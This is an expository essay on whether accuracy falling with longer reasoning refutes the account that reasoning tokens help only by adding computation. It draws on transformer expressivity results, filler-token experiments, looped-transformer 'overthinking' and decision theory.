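# Whether accuracy decline under extended reasoning refutes pure added-computation accounts

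## Reasoning tokens and two accounts of why they help

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It can answer a question immediately or write out intermediate work first. The tokens it generates before its final answer are its reasoning tokens, and together they form the reasoning trace, which much of the literature calls a chain of thought. Early users got a trace by asking for one in the prompt, but developers now train models to write one without being asked. Test-time scaling means using more computation when a model answers, rather than during training, and the simplest way to do this is to let the model write a longer trace. Longer reasoning often raises accuracy, especially on mathematics and other problems that take several steps.

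Researchers disagree about why the reasoning trace helps. Some credit the facts, steps and checks in it, and others credit only the extra computation the model performs as it writes. One objection to the second view is that models in some experiments became less accurate as they reasoned longer, which should not happen if computation is all that matters. Whether this objection succeeds depends partly on how a model gets from reasoning tokens to an answer.

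### How a transformer writes

Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, processes the text so far and yields the next token. The text enters as lists of numbers, one for each token position, and every layer updates every list. These lists inside the network are called hidden states. One part of each layer works on each position separately. The other part, attention, updates a position using information from earlier positions. It assigns weights that add up to one to that position and each earlier one, then takes a weighted average of their information. After the final layer, the network converts the last position's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one.

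That token then joins the text and the next pass begins. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the whole process in one line:

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

Here S(k) is the token sequence after k passes, M is the network, and ⊕ appends the new token to the end. M stays the same from pass to pass, and its only input is the sequence. In practice, the software caches results from earlier positions to save time, but the network would compute the same results again from the same tokens. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person at a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word before each reset.

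A forward pass also performs a limited amount of computation, because the number of layers does not increase with the difficulty of the question. A longer text gives the model more positions to compute at, but each added token adds one position whether it is a digit, a dot or a word.

### Serial and parallel computation

Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 + 59 (which is 467) after three different traces, each thirty tokens long. The first contains worked steps (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408), the second is a row of thirty dots, and the third is part of a story about a fishing village. A strong model would probably get this problem right without a trace, but it stands in for harder ones. Each trace gives the model thirty extra positions at which to compute before it answers.

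The two products in the sum do not depend on each other, so a machine could compute them at the same time, which is called parallel computation. It needs both products before it can compute the 408, and it needs the 408 before it can compute the 467. Computation in which one step needs the result of another is called serial.

Within a forward pass, information moves only up through the layers and forward to later positions. A hidden state in layer 20 can influence layer 21 at the same position or a later one, but never layer 5. Adding positions therefore barely lengthens the longest chain of dependent steps. As Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, information can return to the lower layers only through the written token. A result that took every layer to compute enters the next pass as text at the first layer, and the model can then use every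 layer to work on it.

With worked steps, the model computes 340 and writes it, computes 68 and writes it, and then only has to add them to get 408. With dots, 340 may form at one position and 68 at another, and a later position may add them in a higher layer. But everything from the first product to the final total has to fit into one pass from the lowest layer to the highest. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, observed both patterns in the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 when it solved small systems of equations. With dots, the intermediate values were spread over the dot positions and formed in the same order through the layers as in an immediate answer. With written steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

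Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on the difference. They count the longest chain of elementary operations, each waiting for the one before, that a network can run without passing through a written token. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, they calculate an upper bound of

4370 + 8 · log₂ T

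where T is the number of tokens in the text. The logarithm comes from attention, which has to add up T items; adding them in pairs, then adding the pairs, and so on, takes log₂ T rounds. Doubling the text thus adds 8 operations to the chain. By this formula, thirty dots after a question of twenty tokens lengthen it by about 11 operations out of some 4,400. A single written token that carries a result lets the model begin another chain of about 4,400. These are ceilings, and a trained model may use far less of the depth than they allow.

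Results in complexity theory support the same view more generally. Without a trace, the network's depth limits the number of serial steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a constant-depth transformer that writes T steps can compute anything a circuit of T logic gates can. The benefit depends on the length of the trace. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a trace adds little computational power if it grows only logarithmically with the input's length, but more if it grows linearly.

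The result is different for dots and other filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem but give the model extra positions to compute at. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that such tokens enlarge the set of functions a shallow transformer can compute by making the computation wider, and that they add no serial steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) likewise distinguishes padding tokens, which add width, from repeated passes through the same layers, which add depth. Extra width helps with some problems. For example, if the task is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, each dot can check a different pair. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, use this task and contrast it with reasoning in which a later step depends on the result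 of an earlier one, which filler tokens cannot support.

All these theorems concern what some setting of the network's weights could compute. Training may or may not find that setting.

As far as outsiders can tell, this picture still fits the models in use. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that serial depth in open-weight models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly over recent years. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Designs that feed hidden states back into the network in place of tokens would change the picture greatly, because they give the model a second way to pass information from later layers back to earlier ones.

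### The two accounts

On the pure computation account, reasoning tokens help only because they add computation before the answer, whatever text they form. The worked steps, the dots and the fishing village passage should then help equally, since each is thirty tokens long. On the content account, reasoning tokens help because of the facts, steps and checks they state. The worked steps should then help, while the dots and the fishing village passage should make little difference.

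The dispute dates back to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which made the technique popular. In one of its tests, the model had to output as many dots as there were characters in the equation for the problem, and it did about as well as with no trace. The paper concluded that added computation alone does not explain the benefit. Results with newer models are mixed. Brauer and colleagues report gains from filler on several tasks, while *Think Fast* (2026) reports no overall effect of counting sequences on frontier models.

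Evidence for the other side came from *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (2024), in which Jin, Yu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model. They lengthened the worked examples in the prompt without adding new facts about the problem, for instance by adding steps for rereading the question or checking the answer, and accuracy rose on most of their eight benchmarks. The instruction to "think more steps" alone raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 64.1 to 76.1 percent, but did not change it on SVAMP, another arithmetic set. Examples that contained a mistake still worked if they kept their length. Jin and colleagues inferred from this that the length of the reasoning matters more than its correctness.

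That inference is weaker than it looks. One of the faulty examples has "10 + 8 = 48" where it should have 10 + 38, and the next line gives the correct sum. The example still gives the model a good pattern to follow, and the steps the model then writes for the new question may be sound. The finding concerns what a demonstration has to contain, not what the model's own reasoning tokens have to contain. An instruction to take more steps may also lead the model to check its work more, and those checks are part of the reasoning's content.

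Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, raise similar objections to Jin and colleagues and give the clearest current statement of the dispute, which they describe as between the semantic-trace hypothesis and the forward-pass-computation hypothesis. Based on their experiments, they reject a purely length-based version of the second, but they do not claim that added computation has no effect.

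They define the computation hypothesis as the claim that added tokens give the model more *serial* computation, whether the model generated those tokens or somebody supplied them. But supplied text adds hardly any serial steps of the model's own; it adds width, meaning computation done in parallel. This affects the whole debate, because anyone defending the pure computation account has to decide which of the two resources explains the benefit. If it is width, then dots and worked steps of equal length are equivalent, but the account loses its strongest support, the theorems about serial problems. If it is serial depth, the tokens have to carry results forward, so it matters which tokens they are. The proofs themselves rely on tokens that store intermediate results, which a row of dots does not do. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that these proofs typically have the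 transformer simulate a simpler machine, with the generated tokens recording the machine's state and the contents of its tape.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) studies a game with one phase for gathering samples and another for drawing a conclusion from them. With more reasoning switched on, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens per round on sampling and 2,000 to 5,000 on the conclusion. Yet its losses fell by 3.0 percentage points in the sampling phase and by 10.9 in the conclusion phase. If tokens helped only by adding computation, one might expect the phase that used more tokens to improve more. But the phases are different tasks, and one may have had more room for improvement, so the result is evidence against only the crudest version of the account.

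### Three meanings of "content"

Much of the argument depends on the word "content", which has several meanings. The most obvious is what the text means to a human reader. In this sense, the worked steps have content relevant to the sum, the passage about the fishing village has irrelevant content, and the dots have none.

Content can also mean the identity of the token that goes back into the network, which need not match what a reader takes the token to mean. Suppose a model adds ten to every intermediate result it writes, so that 408 appears in the trace as 418, and subtracts the ten whenever it uses the number. (Levy and colleagues make the same point with different numbers.) A reader would mark the trace wrong, but the model would lose nothing, because the token still varies with the result and carries it to the next pass. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025)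 also reports that the existence of intermediate values matters more than their form. Such private codes are possible in principle, but Korbak and colleagues argue that models tend to use words roughly as people do because they learn from human writing, so the two meanings usually coincide.

In the remaining sense, content is what the hidden states encode, and even the dots have some. The row of dots looks the same after 17 × 24 + 59 as after any other sum, so the tokens themselves carry no information about the problem. The hidden states at those positions do differ, because attention brings in information from the question at each dot, and they can encode the partial products 340 and 68. Brauer and colleagues transplanted stored states at the filler positions from one problem into another and found that the model's answer shifted towards the first problem's answer, which shows that those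 states affect the output.

The fishing village story is the least settled case. If an experimenter wrote it in advance, its words carry no information about the sum, and it gives the model the same extra width as the dots would. If the model wrote it, the choice of words could in principle encode a number, though nobody would expect that without special training. In both cases the story, unlike the dots, adds its own content to the hidden states, and the position that produces the answer can draw on that content as easily as on the question. Brauer and colleagues saw a mild form of this when scrambled filler helped less than orderly filler of the same kind.

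The pure computation account does not have to deny content in every one of these senses. Any computation has to encode its intermediate values somewhere, so defenders of the account can grant that the hidden states hold 340 and 68. They do have to deny that the meaning a reader finds in the text matters. If they take "whatever text they form" strictly, they also have to deny that it matters which tokens the model produces. If nonsense text helped, that would count against the content account in the reader's sense, but the tokens might still carry a code. Dots supplied by someone else cannot carry a code, so a gain from them would be stronger evidence against the content account.

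## The argument from declining accuracy, premise by premise

Critics who cite declining accuracy against the pure computation account rely on three premises:

1. If reasoning tokens contribute only computation, accuracy rises or levels off as a model generates more of them.
2. Accuracy sometimes falls, and the added reasoning causes the fall.
3. What the added tokens say explains the fall better than anything else does.

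So, they conclude, the pure computation account is false.

As stated, the argument does not need its third premise. If premise 1 held without exception, a single fall in accuracy caused by added reasoning would refute the account, whatever the explanation. Premise 3 matters because premise 1 is doubtful for real models. If a model can misuse bare computation, the computation itself might cause the fall, so a critic has to show that the words caused it. Premise 3 is also the only premise that supports the content account, because tokens could do something besides computing without their meaning mattering. For instance, a long text might harm the model just by taking up room.

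### Why more computation should never hurt

Premise 1 has a short derivation. Take a system that gets n steps before it has to answer. Call any complete way of using those steps and choosing an answer a policy, and let A\*(n) be the highest accuracy that any available policy reaches with n steps. Now give the system one more step. If it can ignore the extra step, it can follow its best n-step policy and answer exactly as before, which scores A\*(n). The best policy for n + 1 steps cannot score lower than that:

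A\*(n + 1) ≥ A\*(n)

The same holds at every length, so A\* never falls as computation increases. This is called a monotone gain. A\* also cannot exceed 100 percent, so the improvements must eventually shrink towards zero. A monotone gain that levels off like this is called a saturating gain.

The derivation is sound, and its one condition is mild. Attention can give a surplus position a weight close to zero, and a model that decides for itself when to answer can simply stop. (It loses the second option under forced lengthening, where an experimenter blocks the model's stop signal and inserts a word such as "Wait".)

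But A\*(n) is the accuracy of the best policy for each length, while a trained model has fixed weights and therefore the same policy at every length. If a(n) is the model's accuracy with n tokens, the derivation guarantees only that a(n) ≤ A\*(n). Within that bound, a(n) can rise, fall or do both as n increases.

Suppose a model repeatedly rechecks its answer, and each recheck turns 4 percent of its right answers wrong and 16 percent of its wrong answers right. On questions where it starts at 60 percent accuracy, one recheck raises accuracy to 64 percent. On questions where it starts at 90 percent, one recheck lowers accuracy to 88 percent, and further rechecks lower it towards 80. The best policy on the second set is to keep the first answer, however many rechecks are available, but the model does not do this because it treats every recheck alike. The example does not depend on the content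 of the rechecks.

An experiment by Pfau and colleagues shows how the two curves differ in practice. They took a small model that had learned to solve their three-number task with 184 filler tokens and tested it with fewer. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of tokens and reached 98 percent with about 60 percent of the 184. But they had retrained the final attention layer separately for each number of tokens, so every point on the curve belongs to a slightly different model. This suited their aim of finding out whether the hidden states at the filler positions held useful results, but as evidence about monotone gain, the curve is closer to A\*(n) than to a(n). It does not show how one unchanged model would have done at all those lengths.

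The derivation also does not count against the pure computation account in particular, because it does not assume that tokens contribute only computation. A model whose tokens state facts and checks could also ignore the surplus ones, so the best accuracy attainable with meaningful tokens never falls either. If the derivation described trained models, a measured decline would refute the content account too.

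To single out the pure computation account, premise 1 needs the extra claim that words can mislead a model that fails to ignore them, but computation alone cannot. This claim is empirical, and researchers can test it on looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so add computation without writing any tokens.

### Anytime algorithms and free information

Computer scientists faced a similar question when they designed programs that might have to answer at any moment. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) imagine a robot that classifies objects on a conveyor belt and has more time for some than for others. They coined the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that can be interrupted at any point, always returns an answer, and gives answers that improve in a well-behaved way with time. One of the performance curves they consider has diminishing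 returns, much like a saturating gain.

Dean and Boddy assume, rather than prove, that answers improve with time. One of the eight assumptions they list is that utility increases monotonically with deliberation time. A programmer can often make this true by having the program keep the best answer so far. A route planner can do this easily, because it can measure two routes and discard the longer one. A language model that gets 467 for a sum and later gets 477 usually has only its own judgement to choose between them. If that judgement is poor, the worse answer may replace the better one.

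In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a related theorem about agents that maximise expected utility, meaning that they pick the option with the best average outcome according to their own probabilities. Such an agent never expects to do worse by looking at free information before it decides. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates this with two horses that are equally likely to win. A winning bet pays $1 and a losing bet costs $2, so either bet loses 50 cents on average and the agent should not bet. But suppose one horse has a 3/4 chance of winning in rain and the other has the same chance in sunshine, and an accurate weather forecast is available. After hearing it, the agent can back the favoured horse and expect to gain 25 cents.

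The general proof is very short. Let g(k, j) be the value of act j if the information turns out to be k, multiplied by the probability of k. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the theorem comes down to the order of two operations:

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

The agent picks the best act separately for each possible result on the left side, and one act for all results on the right. An informed agent could always choose the same act whatever it learned, so the left side cannot be smaller. The derivation of premise 1 uses the same reasoning, that an agent with more can ignore the surplus.

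Good's theorem is about new evidence, and reasoning tokens usually bring none from outside. Skyrms extends the theorem to an agent that only thinks, provided the agent trusts its future opinions. This means that if it supposes further thought will leave it 80 percent confident in an answer, it must already be 80 percent confident on that supposition. If a model is known to regularly abandon correct answers as it reasons, its later opinions do not warrant this trust.

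The theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will revise its beliefs as the probability calculus requires and then choose the best act. A trained model may not meet these conditions. Skyrms gives the example of a compulsive loser, who revises correctly and then picks the worst option. Neth shows that an agent unsure whether it will revise correctly can be rationally required to refuse free information, even if it would have revised correctly. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false".

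Even where Good's theorem holds, it concerns only the benefit the agent expects, so a badly calibrated model could expect to benefit from every added token and still lose accuracy. Neth also notes that Good's argument does not work when one person decides whether someone else should learn more before choosing. A developer who sets a model's token budget is in much the same position. The developer can reasonably expect the model to use the extra reasoning badly, and Good's theorem gives no reason to think otherwise.

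### What expressivity theorems prove

Theorems about transformers might seem to support premise 1 more firmly, because they concern the networks in question. Expressivity theorems establish which functions some network of a given kind can compute. London and Kanade's proof that filler tokens enlarge this set for shallow transformers shows where the extra power comes from.

London and Kanade start with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. They assign a filler token to every gate and every wire between gates. Two transformer layers simulate one layer of the circuit. The first copies values to the wire tokens, and the second combines them at the gate tokens. More filler tokens allow larger circuits. Some functions need a larger circuit than any transformer that stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits could match without filler. London and Kanade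 could not prove a strict gain of this kind for transformers whose numerical precision grows slowly with input length.

Like the derivation of premise 1, these results concern the best available policy. The proof constructs suitable weights by hand, along with position codes that assign each filler token a gate or wire to represent, and it may use different weights for inputs of different lengths. The existence of such weights does not show whether a trained model will improve, or even hold steady, when it gets more tokens.

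London and Kanade say explicitly that they prove nothing about learning, and their experiment shows how far what a transformer learns can fall short of what it can compute. They trained two-layer transformers to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. When the training signal came only from the final answer, no version beat chance, with or without filler tokens. When they added correct intermediate values as training targets, the version with filler tokens learned the task and still did well on strings longer than 100 bits, by which point the version without filler was at chance.

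Pfau and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. With filler tokens, their small model solved the three-number task perfectly on lists of twelve items, provided its training also included worked sums that could be done in parallel. When they trained it on filler sequences alone, with lists of fourteen items, it stayed at about 71 percent, no better than when it answered immediately. Training on worked examples in the more usual style, where one step depends on the result of the last, also failed to teach it to use filler in eight of nine runs. The architecture was the same throughout, and so were the weights the model could have learned, so the difference in training determined whether the extra tokens helped.

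### Which pure computation account?

"Tokens help by adding computation" can mean at least three things, listed here from weakest to strongest. The first, about capacity, is that extra tokens, whatever they are, allow some setting of the weights to solve problems that no setting could solve before. The second, about ideal use, adds that a model making the best possible use of its tokens would never lose accuracy by getting more. The third, about average performance, is that the models people actually run gain from reasoning tokens only because of the added computation, and that the words make no difference to how often the models are right.

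A decline in accuracy is compatible with the capacity claim and with the claim about ideal use, since the model may only be falling short of the ideal. A decline could contradict the claim about actual performance, but that claim predicts a monotone gain only if we also assume that computation alone never lowers accuracy.

It is hard to find anyone who defends the bold version. London and Kanade make a claim about capacity, and they expect models by default to write tokens that are meaningful for the problem. Pfau and colleagues conclude that extra tokens can bring computational benefits regardless of which tokens they are, but they say this about certain parallel tasks after special training. They also cite earlier findings that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of 2023, gained nothing from filler tokens on common benchmarks. They expected language models to use filler only if ordinary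 text contained enough parallelizable problems and also taught models how to solve them in parallel.

Wang and Reid describe the computation hypothesis as a claim about actual models, but their version is softer. They write that reasoning tokens help "primarily" through the computation they allow, which leaves some room for content to matter. They also leave open a richer account in which different token sequences make different computations possible. A decline would be unsurprising on that account, since some sequences might set up worse computations than others. But that account no longer includes the clause "whatever they say", and Wang and Reid doubt that behavioural experiments alone could clearly distinguish it from the content account.

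The bold version may be more common as a working assumption than as a theory. Anyone who raises a model's token budget and assumes that accuracy cannot fall is relying on something like it. A real decline is a good reason to drop that assumption, even if we don't know why reasoning tokens help.

### Helping and harming

Suppose a model scores 50 percent with no reasoning, 70 percent after 1,000 tokens and 62 percent after 8,000. On the content account, it gained 20 points from correct steps and lost 8 when later tokens introduced mistakes. But the 20 points might have come from added computation, and the model might have lost the 8 by writing something false and relying on it. Both explanations fit these scores, so explaining the loss does not establish what caused the gain.

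This is a serious gap in the argument, because the pure computation account is meant to explain why tokens help. Its defenders can accept premises 2 and 3 in full, attribute the decline to the tokens' content, and still credit computation with every gain. They would only have to give up the claim that words never affect accuracy.

The mixed view has a problem, however. If a false line in the trace misleads a model, then the tokens in that line must change the hidden states at later positions, and those hidden states must change the answer. It would be strange if only errors could affect the answer this way. In the earlier sum, 17 × 24 + 59, if writing "340 + 68 = 418" can move the model away from the correct total of 467, then writing "340 + 68 = 408" should be able to move it towards 467.

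A defender can answer that correct lines often add nothing new. The hidden states may already encode 408 before the model writes it, so writing it changes little, whereas writing 418 introduces a new value. This is plausible for easy sums, but much less plausible for problems that need more serial steps than one forward pass can perform, because there the correct tokens must contribute something the hidden states could not supply alone.

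The fact that the content of reasoning can lower accuracy is therefore some evidence that content can also raise it. This evidence is stronger for problems with long chains of dependent steps, but it is not proof. An experiment that changes only the words and keeps the number of tokens fixed, at lengths where reasoning raises accuracy, would test the source of the gains more directly.

### Refutation and evidence

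An observation refutes a hypothesis if it could not occur when the hypothesis is true. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, argued in the early twentieth century that scientific hypotheses can rarely be tested this directly. A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

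To predict that accuracy always rises with longer reasoning, a critic has to add at least two assumptions to the pure computation account. One is that the model ignores computation it cannot use well. The other is that the experiment is sound, so that the added reasoning caused any fall in accuracy. When accuracy falls, a defender can reject one of these assumptions and keep the account. Defenders do this when they reply that errors accumulate as noise, that long text dilutes attention, or that models run past the lengths they were trained for. Each reply gives a reason, unrelated to meaning, why a real model might handle extra tokens badly.

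Duhem's point does not make every such reply a good one. A reply is more credible if it leads to predictions of its own that turn out to be true. For instance, if accuracy declines because the traces are longer than those the model saw in training, training on longer traces should postpone the decline.

An observation can count against a hypothesis without refuting it. How strongly it counts depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival is true. Multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis against its rival by this ratio gives the updated odds.

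Some invented numbers show how this applies here. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance, on either account, that a given model fails to ignore surplus tokens. A model that does ignore them will not decline, whichever account is true. Among the models that fail to, suppose that accuracy drops in half of cases if the tokens contribute only computation, and in three quarters of cases if their content matters. Then:

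P(decline | pure computation) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

P(decline | content) = 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45

The likelihood ratio is 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5 in favour of the content account. Someone who began with even odds should now give the pure computation account a probability of 40 percent, a modest change. Five such declines would multiply the odds by 1.5 five times only if they were independent. Models with similar designs and training data are likely to decline for shared reasons, so the fifth decline adds less evidence than the first.

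The 60 percent cancels out of the ratio, so how often models fail to ignore surplus tokens affects how common declines are but not which account they favour. The most important figure is the 0.5, the chance that bare computation lowers accuracy in a model that cannot ignore it. If that chance were 0.1, the ratio would be 7.5, and the probability of the pure computation account would drop from 50 to about 12 percent. If it were zero, one well-established decline would refute the account, as the original argument assumes. Experiments can provide direct evidence about this figure by giving models more computation without more words.

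## Does more computation without words ever lower accuracy?

The more often extra computation lowers accuracy on its own, the less a decline under extended reasoning counts against the pure computation account. Filler tokens and looped transformers can both provide evidence on this, because they give a model extra computation without adding any text about the problem.

### Filler tokens

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) was one of the early tests in which commercial models gained nothing from filler. Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with rows of periods. Pfau and colleagues suspected that the benchmarks might not suit filler, so they designed tasks that suited it.

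In Pfau and colleagues' three-number task, each item is a pair of digits. The model has to decide whether any three items add up to zero in both places, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. At each dot, the model can add one pair of items in one layer and check in the next for a third item that completes the sum. At the answer position, it then only has to detect whether the check succeeded at any dot. Models without dots fell further behind as the lists grew to twelve items, even with five times as many training steps. Pfau and colleagues were looking for a benefit, not for a length at which dots begin to lower accuracy.

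Goyal and colleagues tested a special pause token in *Think Before You Speak* (2024). According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, models trained with the token from the start improved across benchmarks, while models given it only during fine-tuning had mixed results. Those results may include some losses, but such a loss compares models with different training, so it does not show that one model gets worse as it receives more pauses.

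More recent models can use filler without special training. Ryan Greenblatt found that 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's commercial model Gemini 3 Pro from 18 to 34 percent on questions that chain three facts together. Brauer and colleagues then tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four kinds of problem. They told the models to answer without reasoning in words. Each prompt began with five solved examples, followed in the same format by the question, the filler, and the word "Answer:".

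| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler (%) | Kimi K2, without and with filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54 → 72 | – |
| Two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | If bec = 50 and cad = 2·bec − 21, what is 2·cad − 29? | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 |

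Kimi K2 had a slightly easier version of the equations. The effect is not universal, since another large open model, Qwen 3 480B, gained four points on the letter task but nothing on addition. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because a model cannot work on a question it has not read.

Dots, counting sequences and the alphabet helped about equally on the one-fact sums, but scrambled sequences levelled off about 10 points lower. This counts against the claim that tokens help regardless of the text they form. It doesn't support the content account either, since "1 2 3 4 5" is no more informative about Mozart than "4 1 5 3 2". Scrambled filler seems to interfere with the computation in some way unrelated to the question.

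A model can also write the filler itself. Kimi K2.5, a later version trained to reason, wrote it as instructed in 927 of 1,300 attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7 percent to 39.2 percent with 25 dots and to 45.8 percent with 25 counting tokens. Counting may have helped more partly because a number can take up two tokens, while a dot takes one.

Accuracy rose as the filler got longer, levelled off, and began to fall at very long lengths. The fall matters here because dots have no content that could mislead a model, but it is weak evidence that extra computation lowers accuracy. Brauer and colleagues mention it only in passing and elsewhere describe the pattern as diminishing returns. On the equations, accuracy was still higher with every length of filler they tried than with none. The solved examples also contain filler, so a question followed by 500 dots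 may come at the end of a prompt with about 3,000 of them, and the length of the whole prompt could be what lowers accuracy.

The two-fact sums show a less obvious sign of harm, because the average gain hides many individual losses. With counting filler, DeepSeek V3 changed 135 of 1,500 answers (9 percent) from wrong to right, but its net gain was only about 3 points. So roughly 6 percent of answers must have gone from right to wrong, which is more than a quarter of those it got right without filler. Some of these would have flipped with almost any change to the prompt, because the model was barely getting them right.

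### What the dots carry

Brauer and colleagues also found that, in DeepSeek V3, the position that produces the answer normally draws directly on the question. When filler is present, that position draws mostly on the filler positions, which draw on the question and on one another.

The researchers used 500 pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts. In each pair, they transplanted the model's stored states at 100 dots from one question, the donor, into its run on the other. The donor's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases.

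The same operation on 409 pairs of equation problems had an effect more relevant to overthinking. It changed the model's answer 34.7 percent of the time, but only 6.4 percent of answers became the donor's. Most of the changed answers were wrong without matching the donor's. The visible text was the same row of dots in every case, so wrong hidden states at filler positions can make an answer wrong even when the text contains no false words.

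Ordinary failures with filler also occur in steps that the model's output doesn't show. Brauer and colleagues read intermediate hidden states by passing them through the model's final step, which converts a state into a ranking of tokens. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum of two facts wrong with ten dots as filler, both facts were usually readable in these states, but their sum was not. The correct sum ranked among the top two numbers in 21.7 percent of the problems the model got right and in 2.0 percent of those it got wrong.

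### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer passes the text's hidden states through a block of layers, then feeds the output back into the first layer of the block. After a set number of passes, the network converts the result into the next token.

Unlike a row of dots, a loop adds serial steps, because each pass starts from the finished result of the one before. Ouro-1.4B, a small looped language model, has a block of 24 layers, so the four passes it makes in training form a chain of 96 layers, and six passes form a chain of 144.

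Researchers called this kind of failure "overthinking" before reasoning models existed. In *Shallow-Deep Networks* (2019), Kaya, Hong and Dumitras used the word for cases where a network can answer from an earlier layer and the remaining layers make the answer worse. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, trace the study of overthinking in loops to two earlier papers. The first, from 2021, showed that recurrent networks trained on easy problems could solve harder ones by running for more iterations. The second, *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), by Bansal and colleagues, showed that too many iterations made such networks worse. To prevent this, they changed the training and supplied the original problem again at every iteration, so that the network could not lose it.

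Looped language models can be divided similarly. Carry loops receive the prompt once and then have only what their hidden states preserve, while re-read loops receive the prompt again at every pass. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models of both types by reading the predicted next token after every pass.

| Model | Type | Passes in training | Passes in the test | Accuracy from pass to pass |
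|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | carry | 4 | 6 | best at pass 3 or 4, then falls (0.605 to 0.580) |
| Ouro-Thinking (two sizes) | carry | 4 | 6 | best at pass 1 or 2 on most datasets, then falls |
| LoopUS-1.7B | carry | up to 20 | 20 | 0.240 to 0.421 after one further pass, then flat |
| Huginn | re-read | random, 32 on average | 16 | 0.454 to 0.620, then flat |
| Parcae | re-read | random, 8 on average | 8 | gains 2 to 4 points, then flat |
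| Rec-OLMo | re-read | random, 16 on average | 16 | gains 2 to 4 points, then flat |

Ouro-1.4B also became overconfident. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from a low of 5.7 points to 8.7 after the last pass.

These figures measure how often a model correctly predicts the next token of the prompt, not whether it solves the problem. The contrast between Ouro and Huginn is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Ouro-1.4B ran for 1.5 times as many passes as in training, while Huginn ran for half its usual number. Huginn's result shows that sixteen passes need not lower accuracy, but this test did not run it beyond its usual range.

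An unfamiliar depth cannot explain the results for Ouro-Thinking, the versions of Ouro tuned for reasoning, because they began to worsen well before their fourth pass. Looping changed more correct first guesses to wrong ones than wrong ones to correct ones (9.1 against 7.0 percent in the smaller version). The tuning itself may explain the decline. It targets the text a model writes, so the later passes may have become better at producing answers and worse at predicting a user's prompt.

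### A second pass that helps on average

Fu, You and colleagues (2026), in *Think-at-Hard*, tested loops on the solutions a model has to produce, as well as on whole problems. They rebuilt the Ouro design on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and trained it with two passes for every token. Its predictions on held-out solutions came out as follows:

- 71.0 percent were right after both passes.
- 8.7 percent were wrong after the first pass and right after the second.
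- 2.1 percent were right after the first pass and wrong after the second.
- 18.2 percent were wrong after both.

Fu and colleagues call the 2.1 percent "latent overthinking" because the damage happens in the hidden states. Even so, the second pass raised accuracy from 73.1 to 79.7 percent.

The same arithmetic applies here as to a model that keeps rechecking its answers. The second pass repaired about 32 percent of the wrong predictions and broke about 3 percent of the right ones. If those rates stayed fixed and the first pass were right with probability p, the second would change accuracy by

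0.32 × (1 − p) − 0.03 × p

The second pass's net effect on accuracy is positive when the first pass is right 73 percent of the time (p = 0.73) and falls to zero at about 92 percent (using the unrounded rates). On easier text, where the first pass was right more often than that, the second pass would lower accuracy, though the rates would probably change with the text as well.

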